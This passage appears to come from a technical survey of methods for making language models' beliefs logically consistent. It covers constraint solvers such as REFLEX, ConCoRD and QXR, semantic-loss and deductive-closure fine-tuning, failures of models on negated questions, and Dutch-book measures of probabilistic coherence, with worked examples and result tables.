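REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points but hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy had risen by 3.2 points on the questions used to tune its settings, so most of that gain did not carry over to new questions. The contrast with ConCoRD is partly due to measurement, because REFLEX checks beliefs against rules that the model itself generated.

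The researchers examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had failed to generate an important rule. For example, no rule mentioned the other lung, so the system concluded that a person can't survive the loss of one. In another 30%, the solver had left a false belief in place. Bad rules contributed to about 10% of the failures. These percentages are shares of failed questions, so they don't measure how many of the generated rules were bad.

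### Why checking pairs is not enough

ConCoRD and maieutic prompting look for relations between two claims at a time. Some contradictions need at least three:

- The museum is open whenever the library is open.
- The library is open on Mondays.
- The museum is closed on Mondays.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. The first two are compatible if the museum is open on Mondays, the first and third if the library is closed on Mondays, and the second and third if the museum sometimes closes while the library is open. An NLI model that judges every pair correctly will therefore miss the conflict. REFLEX can represent it because its rules allow several premises, but only if the model happens to generate the right rule.

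A conflict can involve any number of claims. For example, suppose each switch in a ring is either up or down, and each pair of neighbors has one claim, either "same position" or "different positions". If an odd number of the claims are "different positions", the whole set is contradictory, but removing any one claim makes it consistent.

Pairwise checks can also report conflicts that don't exist. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) notes that the chance of at least one reported inconsistency grows with the number of statements. If a judge wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one contradiction in 36% of consistent sets of 10 claims and 99% of consistent sets of 30.

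### Judging whole sets of claims

In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) use no explicit constraints. They ask a language model whether a whole set of claims can be true together, and their system, QXR, uses the answers to find which claims to remove.

If the model judges the set inconsistent, QXR looks for a minimal inconsistent subset, also called a minimal unsatisfiable core. It splits the set in half. If one half is inconsistent by itself, the search continues there. If neither is, the conflict must include claims from both. QXR then holds one half fixed while it finds which claims in the other half are necessary for the conflict, and repeats this the other way around. If the three claims about the museum were among 30 others, the search would narrow the set to those three.

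QXR then removes a hitting set, which contains at least one claim from every conflict found. Suppose the original claims also include "the museum gives tours of its open galleries every Monday". This contradicts "the museum is closed on Mondays", so removing the claim about closing resolves both conflicts, while any other repair has to remove two claims. QXR repeats the whole process until the model classifies the remaining claims as consistent.

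For N claims, the number of calls to the model grows at most in proportion to I × k × log N, where I is the number of rounds and k the size of the largest conflict. Comparing all pairs takes 435 calls for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. He and colleagues don't report how many calls QXR made. In one of their datasets, each set has about four conflicts of two claims each, which by this formula would probably take several dozen calls.

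They compared QXR with prompting the model once for the largest consistent subset. In the table, precision is the share of kept claims that belong in a correct repair, and recall is the share of claims in that repair that the method kept. VitaminC and FEVER are fact-checking datasets, and RAMDocs contains search results with conflicting answers.

| Judge and dataset | Single prompt: precision | Single prompt: recall | QXR: precision | QXR: recall |
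|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, VitaminC | 99.7 | 61.7 | 97.5 | 95.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, VitaminC | 98.4 | 92.6 | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, FEVER | 99.5 | 98.4 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, RAMDocs | 85.2 | 83.9 | 85.4 | 99.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, RAMDocs | 96.2 | 81.4 | 88.7 | 85.4 |

The single prompt usually removed too much. QXR kept more of the valid claims in most cases, generally with slightly lower precision. It did worse overall than the single prompt with Opus 4.6 on FEVER, where the single prompt was nearly perfect, and with Sonnet 4.5 on RAMDocs.

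These results provide less evidence about larger conflicts than the theory might suggest, because all the conflicts planted in VitaminC are pairs and He and colleagues did not run a pairwise method for comparison. Their scoring also accepts any smallest repair, so keeping the false claim of a contradictory pair scores the same as keeping the true one. QXR has no way to select the true one. In these experiments it treats the whole set as a single group, so each round finds one conflict and removes one of its claims using a fixed tie-breaking rule.

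### When a constraint is wrong

A wrong constraint can turn a true belief into a false one. REFLEX's model once inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery from the premises that some animals do and that a spider is an animal. The same inference would apply to giraffes, and a solver that gave such a rule enough weight would reject the correct belief that giraffes don't catch prey with trickery.

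Mitchell and colleagues counted how often ConCoRD's changes helped and how often they did harm.

| Task | Changes for the better | Changes for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, Macaw-3B | 723 | 277 |
| Questions about images, LXMERT | 576 | 238 |
| Questions with an added source sentence, T5-3B | 168 | 69 |

On each of the three tasks, between 28% and 29% of the changes were for the worse. Some of these came from correct constraints, which do damage when they link a true belief to a false one that the model holds more firmly. In one REFLEX failure, the model correctly rejected the claim that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water. But it was confident that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. The claim follows from these two false beliefs, so the solver accepted it.

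*BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) measured errors in the rules separately. Its dataset has 3,000 reasoning steps, some valid and some not, with every premise and conclusion labeled true or false. GPT-4 judged 79.2% of the steps correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on whether their statements were true.

| Reasoning step | All statements true | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
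| Valid | 92.1% | 75.2% |
| Invalid | 42.1% | 90.0% |

When every statement was true, GPT-4 accepted 58% of the invalid steps. One such step goes from "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts heat" to "armor conducts electricity." The conclusion is true, but the premises don't support it.

An invalid rule of this kind does little harm when the model is right about the conclusion, because a rule with a true conclusion is never broken. But if the model believes a false conclusion, it will probably also judge bad arguments for it to be valid, and the solver then counts each argument as further support. A model that supplies both the beliefs and the rules can therefore make the same mistake in both, and checking one against the other won't reveal it. In the extreme case, the older GPT-3 curie accepted almost everything, and was the most consistent (98.1%) but least accurate of the four models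 that Clark and colleagues tested.

Newer models separate validity from plausibility much better, at least in formal logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared accuracy on syllogisms where logic agrees with intuition and syllogisms where the two conflict. Accuracy was lower on the conflicting ones, falling from 85.3% to 53.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 100% to 98.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 99.2% to 98.4% for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. Everyday reasons are harder to judge than syllogisms because they usually leave something unstated. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) found that even human annotators give noisy answers when asked whether several premises together entail a claim.

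Correct rules can also spread a wrong answer. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) studies systems that ask questions in random order and skip any whose answer follows from earlier ones. If each rule has one premise, a single wrong answer makes one fact wrong on average, the same as with no rules. A wrong answer that would make k facts wrong, including itself, does so only if its question comes before the other k − 1. Otherwise an earlier correct answer already settles that question. The chance of coming first is 1/k, so the average number of wrong facts is k × 1/k = 1.

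Rules with several premises, like those in REFLEX, upset this balance. Suppose 100 rules share the false premise "a spider is a rodent". Each combines it with a different fact, such as "rodents have fur", to reach a false conclusion, such as "a spider has fur". By Gui and Shen's formula, a wrong "yes" to the shared premise causes about nine facts to be rejected on average, and the final set of answers is still consistent.

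A solver that weighs all the answers together can do better. If every rule has one premise and only one answer is wrong, choosing the consistent set closest to the original answers fully corrects the mistake when keeping it would force at least two other facts to change. This depends on the other answers being right. A model that answers that a spider is a rodent may also answer that spiders have fur, and the two wrong answers would then support each other.

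### Limiting the damage

All these systems except QXR weight their constraints, as BeliefBank does, but the right weights are hard to choose. The best value of β in ConCoRD was about 0.8 on BeliefBank, between 0.2 and 0.4 on questions about images, and about 0.1 when the system compared answers with a sentence from a reliable source. Mitchell and colleagues needed labeled questions from each task to find these values.

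Thresholds remove the least certain constraints before the solver runs. ConCoRD discards relations below a minimum probability, and its results depended less on this cutoff than on β. REFLEX drops the rule linking a claim to its negation if the model's scores for the two are within 0.3 of each other.

The more claims a true belief entails, the more chances there are for a clash, and a few falsely detected clashes may be enough for ConCoRD's solver to reject the belief. To counter this, ConCoRD scores an entailment higher when both claims are true than when it holds only because the first is false. This raised the F1 of Macaw-3B from 88.6 to 93.1, though it slightly lowered accuracy in one of the image tests.

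Another option is to leave a conflict partly unresolved. The system of Salla and colleagues can withdraw a commitment without declaring the opposite true. It also lets the model keep an answer but commit to less of what the answer implies. For QXR, He and colleagues propose that a judge could give a probability of inconsistency instead of a verdict. QXR could then ask again or abstain when the probability is close to the cutoff. They also suggest weighting claims by the reliability of their sources, so that the claim from the less reliable source is removed first. They have not tested either idea. They warn that some inconsistencies reflect real disagreement between sources, and that removing a claim in those cases could suppress a valid minority view.

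## Fine-tuning with a penalty for inconsistent answers

A constraint solver has to run again for every new set of answers, and it doesn't make the model itself any more consistent. Fine-tuning can instead build the constraints into the model's weights. Training reduces a penalty through many small adjustments to the weights, so the penalty has to change smoothly with the model's probabilities. A solver's output can't be used as the penalty because it stays the same under most small changes in those probabilities and then suddenly flips.

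### Turning a rule into a penalty

Tao Li and colleagues built such penalties in 2019 with fuzzy logic, which extends operations such as "and" and "implies" from true and false to values in between. In 2020, Akari Asai and Hannaneh Hajishirzi used antonyms to create extra training examples. Cheng and colleagues classify this method as an approach to negation.

A fuzzy penalty depends on how the rule is written, as Calanzone, Teso and Vergari point out in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025). One common version scores "A implies B" as p(B) divided by p(A), capped at 1. If p(A) is 0.9 and p(B) is 0.3, the score is 0.33. The logically equivalent rule "not B implies not A" scores 0.1/0.7, or 0.14.

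The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this problem because it depends only on which truth assignments satisfy the rule. It is the negative logarithm of the total probability of those assignments. Suppose A is "a daffodil is a flower" and B is "a daffodil is mortal", with the same probabilities as before.

| A | B | Probability | Satisfies "A implies B"? |
|---|---|---|---|
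| true | true | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | yes |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | no |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the loss is −ln 0.37 = 0.99. In general,

L = −ln[1 − p(A)(1 − p(B))]

Training reduces this loss by both raising p(B) and lowering p(A). In log odds, the push on B is three times as strong as the push on A. This ratio equals p(B) divided by 1 − p(A), so the belief that the model holds less firmly moves more. If p(B) were 0.05, the loss would mainly lower p(A), and the model would start to unlearn that a daffodil is a flower. A MaxSAT solver also tends to reject the less confident of two conflicting beliefs, even if that belief is true.

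Logic alone therefore can't determine which belief to change. A model can also satisfy every rule of this form by rejecting every claim or, if the rules contain no negations, by accepting every claim.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, measure how easily a model could satisfy a rule by chance. If every claim has a probability of 0.5, an implication holds with probability 0.75 and so provides 0.415 bits of information. The rule that exactly one of two claims is true holds with probability 0.5 and provides 1 bit. A full set of labels for n claims provides n bits. Ordinary next-word training resembles a full set of labels because it specifies every word of the text. The researchers conclude that replacing it with weaker logical rules may not give a model a stronger training signal, though they did not train any models to test this.

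The semantic loss also penalizes some coherent probabilities. If A implies B, coherence requires only that p(B) be at least as high as p(A), so 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B are coherent. But the loss multiplies probabilities as if the claims were independent, which gives a 20% chance that A is true and B is false, and a loss of 0.22. The loss reaches zero only if p(A) is 0 or p(B) is 1. For a claim and its negation, 0.7 and 0.3 add up to one but still have a loss of 0.54. The semantic loss therefore favors confidence as well as consistency, as the two terms of contrast-consistent search do. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what a model learns.

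Labeling A as true or false removes much of the ambiguity. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari noted in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) that the loss by itself can make a model less accurate, so they combine each rule with a label for A. If the label is "true", only the first row of the table remains. The loss becomes −ln(0.9 × 0.3) = 1.31, and training can reduce it only by raising the two probabilities. In effect, the label for A also labels B as true. If the label is "false", the last two rows remain. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p(A), so the model learns to reject A without learning anything about B.

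### Training on labeled facts and rules

Calanzone and colleagues first tested this on BeliefBank's facts and rules, using Macaw-Large, a model with 770 million parameters. The training facts concern seven entities: an albatross, a computer, an ant, an adder, an ape, a cypress and a daffodil. Of the 1,072 labeled facts, 796 can serve as the "if" part of a rule, and the other 276 appear only as conclusions. In the main experiment, the model received labels for the 796 and had to infer the other 276 from the rules. Applying the 2,224 general rules to the seven entities produced 14,005 specific ones. The test set had 12,636 facts about 85 entities not seen in training.

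For each specific rule, the training program queries the model about the claims involved and computes the loss from its probabilities. A rule with many claims has too many truth assignments to list, so a compiler translates each rule into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that computes the total exactly. On BeliefBank, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

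Without any training, Macaw-Large had an F1 of 0.81 and satisfied 83% of the applicable rules. ConCoRD, which repairs the answers with a solver, reached 0.91 and 91%. The table compares semantic-loss training to ordinary fine-tuning, which uses the labels but not the rules.

| True labels used | F1, ordinary | F1, semantic loss | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
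| 796 "if" facts | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| About 54 random facts (5%) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| About 107 random facts (10%) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| About 804 random facts (75%) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed in the first row partly because about nine in ten of the facts are false, and the model learned to answer "false" almost every time. That row therefore exaggerates the need for the rules, and the last row is a fairer comparison. There, ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.97 with 804 random labels, some of them for conclusions. The semantic loss reached 0.96 with a similar number of labels, none of them for the facts that appear only as conclusions, so the rules supplied most of what the model would have learned from those labels.

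The evidence that the method needs less data is weaker. With 54 labels, the semantic loss made the model more consistent, but its F1 was no better than before training. With 107 labels, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly more accurate.

As in the earlier BeliefBank tests, the answer key favors any method that uses these rules. Calanzone and colleagues think the training carried over to new entities because those entities resemble the old ones. A model that has learned about an albatross can apply much of what it learned to a sparrow hawk. The trained model was also faster than ConCoRD, which uses a solver. It answered all the questions in 2,405 seconds, while ConCoRD took 3,669.

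### When training on one rule breaks another

The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B on different kinds of rules. One version learned only that a claim and its negation must have opposite truth values, which requires no ground-truth labels. A second learned implications, together with labels for the "if" facts. A third learned both kinds of rules. The second and third versions used about 716 labels. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The scores are averages over four prompt formats.

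| Model | F1 | Consistent on implications | Consistent on negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| The same, with two examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 52.3 |
| Llama-2-70B, untrained | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 44.9 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 116.9 |
| 7B, negation only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| 7B, implications and labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
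| 7B, both rules and labels | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

The version trained on implications was nearly perfect on plain claims, but it gave a claim and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. It must have been ignoring the "not" in statements like "a poodle is not a dog". Probes fitted only to statements without "not" make the same mistake. Adding the negation rule removed most of these contradictions, but F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.75.

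The version trained on negation alone comes closest to learning from logic without labels, and its F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The paper's text describes this as a 19% improvement, but its table shows a drop of that size. The 0.22 is an average over two prompt formats with very different results. When the model had to answer "yes" or "no", it was consistent on every negation pair, but its F1 was 0.44. When it had to answer "right" or "wrong", its consistency and F1 were both zero. In the yes/no format, the model probably accepted nearly every plain claim and rejected nearly every negated one. On 2,635 statements from another dataset, EntailmentBank, the same model never answered "no".

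Results on EntailmentBank also show that a model can easily pass a test that contains only implications. The version trained on implications satisfied 98% of them, compared with 59% to 87% for the untrained model, depending on the length of the argument. But in the "yes" or "no" format, this version answered "yes" to 2,557 of the statements and "no" to none. Every statement in the dataset is true, so the test can't detect whether a model also accepts false ones. The version trained on both rules rejected some statements and satisfied only 68% to 69% of the implications.

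Training also reduced general language ability, raising perplexity by 19% in the version trained on both rules. Calanzone and colleagues consider this rise harmless, and ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled perplexity. They report no change in perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B, on which training with the combined rules raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.73.

In a further test, Llama-2-7B was trained on the properties of six broad categories, including dogs, cats and boats, then asked whether 432 more specific kinds have those properties. Training raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.72, while two examples in the prompt raised it only to 0.47. Consistency on negation improved from 0.26 to 0.42 but remained poor.

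Bishwamittra Ghosh and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of work to fact-checking with negation, conjunction and disjunction, and fine-tuned models on labeled claims. Such a training set can be built from labels for simple facts. If we know whether A and B are true, a truth table gives the labels for "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". This can quickly add training examples without adding any independent ground-truth labels.

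### Training on a model's own deductions

All these methods need someone to supply the rules. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had the model produce related claims itself, as maieutic prompting and REFLEX do, and then trained it on the result. The deductive closure of a set of claims is everything that follows from it. For Llama-2-7B, the procedure without labeled training data was as follows:

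1. The model writes about a hundred factual claims, called seeds.
2. For each seed, it writes claims that follow from the seed and claims that contradict it.
3. It estimates the probability that each claim is true, using a prompt that contains five labeled examples.
4. A program chooses the most probable consistent truth assignment for each seed and its related claims.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the model these verdicts.

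If the seed is true, every claim that follows from it must be true and every claim that contradicts it must be false. If the seed is false, the other claims can each be true or false. For a seed with one implied claim and one contradicting claim, five of the eight possible truth assignments are therefore consistent.

Suppose the seed is "Emperor Meiji was the last emperor of Japan", with an invented probability of 0.6. The model deduces that Japan had no emperor after Meiji and gives that claim a probability of 0.2. It also writes a contradicting claim, that Meiji's son became emperor, and gives that 0.9. The table shows four of the eight assignments.

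| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Product | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 0.432 | no |
| false | false | true | 0.288 | yes |
| false | true | true | 0.072 | yes |
| true | true | false | 0.012 | yes |

Judging each claim separately would give the first row. The program chooses the second row, which correctly marks the seed false. But an "implication" that doesn't follow can make the program mark a true seed false in the same way. The researchers checked 100 generated implications and contradictions by hand and found 74 valid. When the model checked them, it kept 33, of which 27 were valid. The check therefore removed 20 of the 26 invalid ones, but also 47 valid ones.

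The method was tested on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and other entities. The count of true labels leaves out the five examples in the scoring prompt.

| Training data | True labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, four labeled examples in the prompt | 4 | 71.7 |
| Seeds only | 0 | 80.0 |
| Seeds and deductions, without step 4 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Seeds and deductions, with step 4 | 0 | 83.5 |
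| Ordinary fine-tuning on labeled claims | 20 | 77.2 |
| Deductions from the labeled claims | 20 | 80.6 |
| Deductions from seeds and labeled claims | 20 | 84.9 |

Training on the seeds alone produced about 70% of the gain from the full method without labels, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The consistency step was useful mainly as a filter. Without it, the deductions left the model worse than one trained on the seeds alone.

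A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Akyürek and colleagues counted how often the model accepted both claims and how often it got both right. The other two columns, for pairs where it rejected both claims or got both wrong, can be calculated from these counts and the model's overall accuracy.

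| Method | Accepted both | Rejected both | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 34.4 | 18.4 | 36.8 | 10.4 |
| Seeds only | 20.4 | 28.8 | 47.6 | 3.2 |
| Contradictions | 12.0 | 36.8 | 47.6 | 3.6 |
| Implications and contradictions | 19.2 | 27.6 | 49.6 | 3.6 |

By the researchers' measure, training on contradictions produced the most coherent model, which accepted both claims in only 12% of pairs. But it got both claims right only as often as the model trained on seeds alone. In nearly all of the pairs where it no longer accepted both claims, it now rejected both. That is still a mistake, though not a contradiction, since Zendaya could have grown up in a third country. The training had made the model less likely to answer "true" but no better at telling which claim was true.

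Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method improves the answer to a question if two conditions hold. The seeds that lead to the question must have a probability of at least p* of being correct, and seeing a correct seed must multiply the chance of a right answer by at least 1/p* on average. For example, if 80% of the seeds are correct, a correct seed has to raise a 40% chance to at least 50%. The proof leaves out the consistency step, so it explains why training on related text can help but doesn't show whether using logic helps.

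Deductions helped more when the new information came from outside the model. After ordinary training on statements like "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", Llama could name the child of a given parent only 2.2% of the time. When the training data included the model's own deductions, which sometimes restated the fact in reverse, accuracy rose to 48.3%. In another test, the researchers taught the model ten new facts and asked it questions that combined them with what it already knew. Accuracy rose from 0.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 30.0% with two kinds of deductions. With a thousand new facts, it rose only from 4.1% to 15.4%.

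These experiments label each new statement as true, but the statements in the second test were false. One was that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a Finnish sport. The model concluded that he was born in Finland, which doesn't follow even if the first claim is true. By the researchers' count, only about a third of the deductions in this test strictly followed. The method can therefore train a model on the consequences of a false claim, along with some guesses. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use it to train models on consistent misinformation.

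### Repeating the same answer after "not"

Negation was the weak point of the models that Calanzone and colleagues trained, and much newer models still struggle with it. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, answering without worked examples, was consistent in only 50% of cases with nested negation, compared with 86% for propositional logic. Fine-tuning on negated sentences helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, according to earlier work reviewed in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). The same paper found that accuracy can change greatly depending on whether a sentence uses a negative prefix or the word "not".

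*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Its 105,048 examples were built from six existing datasets, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated version, at rates from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the answer changed, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

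Negated questions are odd, and a model may sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake. But other patterns suggest a more specific weakness. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, although higher confidence should make the answer easier to avoid. They also tended to give certain replies to negated questions. A model that usually answers "Paris" when asked for a city that is not a given country's capital will usually be wrong when the country is France.

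#### What happens inside the model

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" through Gemma 3 12B. It first changes how the model processes words such as "the capital of", and from there it reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer. There, the activations change in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting this direction from the activations restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

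In the later layers, some attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, retrieve less about the original answer. Other heads strengthen the general category, such as cities. Certain neurons then tend to promote the same member of that category whatever the original answer was. The model therefore weakens "Madrid", strengthens a frequent replacement such as "Paris", and outputs whichever ends up stronger. It doesn't reliably use "Madrid" to work out what to exclude.

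When negation fails and the model repeats its original answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. In one attention head, the share of attention on the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% when negation succeeded and from 38% to 17% when it failed.

The researchers attribute the failures mainly to weak suppression of the original answer, but their interventions suggest that the neurons that promote an alternative matter at least as much. Completely removing what the selected heads retrieved from the answer words fixed only 5% of the failures. Doubling the effect of negation on the selected neurons fixed 41%, and doing both fixed 42%.

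#### Training for a larger change

Their training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), exaggerates the change that negation already produces. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. For every token, ALiT computes a target:

target = original logit + β × (negated logit − original logit)

At β = 1, the target is the model's current score under negation. The method chooses the smallest β ≥ 1 for which some other token beats the original answer by a required margin. This margin is a fixed share of the original answer's lead over its closest competing token, so a confident answer gets a stronger correction. The table shows two invented cases in which the share is one half.

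| Case | Token | Original logit | Negated logit | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident (β = 2) | Madrid | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| | Paris | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| More confident (β = 3.5) | Madrid | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| | Paris | 6 | 7 | 9.5 |

Before training, the model would repeat "Madrid" in both cases. ALiT trains the model to match the target probabilities and adds a second penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

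The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from the PopQA dataset and compared ALiT with three existing methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a chosen alternative answer, unlikelihood training lowers the probability of an unwanted answer, and direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The table shows results on the five datasets not used in training. Variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each category.

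| Method | Changed its answer | New answer of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The three older methods each changed answers slightly more often than ALiT but relied on a shortcut. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model a few stock replies, and the other two often produced answers of the wrong kind. ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 78.0 to 77.7.

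ALiT may not have stopped the model from habitually giving its favorite answers. In a separate breakdown of cases where the original answer was also the model's favorite, ALiT raised the rate of changed answers only from 34% to 40%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 19%. These figures are hard to reconcile with ALiT's overall rate of 85%, because its rate in the remaining cases was also lower, at 67%.

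The ALiT objective builds each target from the model's own scores and uses no true labels, so it treats the model's wrong answers the same way as its right ones. Gemma answered only about 22% of the ordinary PopQA questions correctly. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is still a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Australia?" ALiT would train the model to avoid "Sydney" on the second question, which would make the two answers consistent but might replace a correct answer with a wrong one, "Canberra".

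### Calculating negation instead of learning it

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that language models can't avoid errors on negation because they spread probability over all possible sentences. "A" and "not A" share that probability with every other sentence, so their probabilities add up to less than one.

The probability that a model writes a sentence is different from the probability that the sentence is true, which matters for any penalty that uses next-word probabilities. If we ask a model whether A is true, "yes" and "no" can share nearly all the probability. Richardson and colleagues adjusted next-word probabilities to reflect whether a word is an acceptable continuation, then tested twelve pretrained models. On negation, the models beat chance in only 16% to 23% of examples. On implications, larger models often did worse,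 with scores falling from 80% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45% for the largest they tested.

One possible reason is that "dog" finishes the sentence "A golden retriever is a" more naturally than "mammal" does. A model that prefers "dog" breaks the implication under this measure, even if it would label both claims true. The researchers caution that the result doesn't show that larger models are worse at reasoning.

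Asher and Bhar avoid asking the model about negated claims. Their program instead finds the probability of the claim without "not" and subtracts it from one. They report that this raised accuracy by 13% on one test of whether one sentence follows from another, and by 91% on a second. Their model needed labeled examples, but none with negation. The subtraction guarantees that the two probabilities add up to one, but they can still be wrong. If the model gives a false claim a probability of 0.9, the program gives its true negation 0.1.

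## Betting against a model's probabilities to measure and train coherence

Setting the probability of a claim's negation to one minus the claim's probability makes the two coherent, but probabilities can also be inconsistent across many related claims. An old idea from probability theory provides a single measure of all such inconsistencies. It treats the stated probabilities as prices for bets and calculates how much a bettor could be certain of winning.

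### De Finetti's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a claim and its negation. If the forecaster treats these probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 when the statement is true, a bettor can sell the forecaster one of each for $1.02. Exactly one ticket pays, so the forecaster loses two cents whether or not the claim is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the two probabilities added up to less than one, the bettor would buy both tickets from the forecaster instead.

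In 1937 Bruno de Finetti published a theorem stating that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them. Coherent probabilities allow no Dutch book because they all come from one distribution. Every bet priced at those probabilities has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no set of bets can win in every case.

The other direction is more useful for testing models. Whenever probabilities are incoherent, some set of bets will expose it. A search over all possible bets therefore covers everything the rules of probability require of those events, while a list of separate checks might miss something. For this reason, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the theorem to evaluate and train language models.

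### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, carry out this search with a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. They first list the outcomes that the events can distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. A bet costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens. The largest guaranteed profit is

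ℓ(p) = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The limit on the total stake is necessary because doubling every bet would otherwise double the profit.

In one example, a model forecast a stock's next-day return. Here z is that return divided by the standard deviation of the stock's recent returns.

| Event | Stated probability | Bet | Money now | Nearest coherent probability |
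|---|---|---|---|---|
| z from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buy ⅓ | pay 0.1333 | 0.4111 |
| z from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buy ⅓ | pay 0.1278 | 0.3944 |
| z from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sell ⅓ | receive 0.2722 | 0.8056 |

The first two events exclude each other and together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to the third's, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys the two parts and sells the whole, gaining 0.0111 per unit staked at the start. If z falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchased bets pays ⅓ and the bettor owes ⅓ on the sold bet. Otherwise, no bet pays. The bettor keeps the initial gain in both cases.

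The last column shows that this profit is also a distance. The smallest change that makes the three probabilities coherent spreads the gap of 0.0334 evenly, moving each by 0.0111. In general,

ℓ(p) = min over π of [max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|]

where π ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes. To see why the profit can't exceed this distance, suppose some coherent probabilities q lie within d of the model's on every event. If q were correct, the expected profit of the bets would be Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most d because the stakes total at most one. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than an expected one. The minimax theorem, a standard result from game theory, shows that some set of bets reaches the limit.

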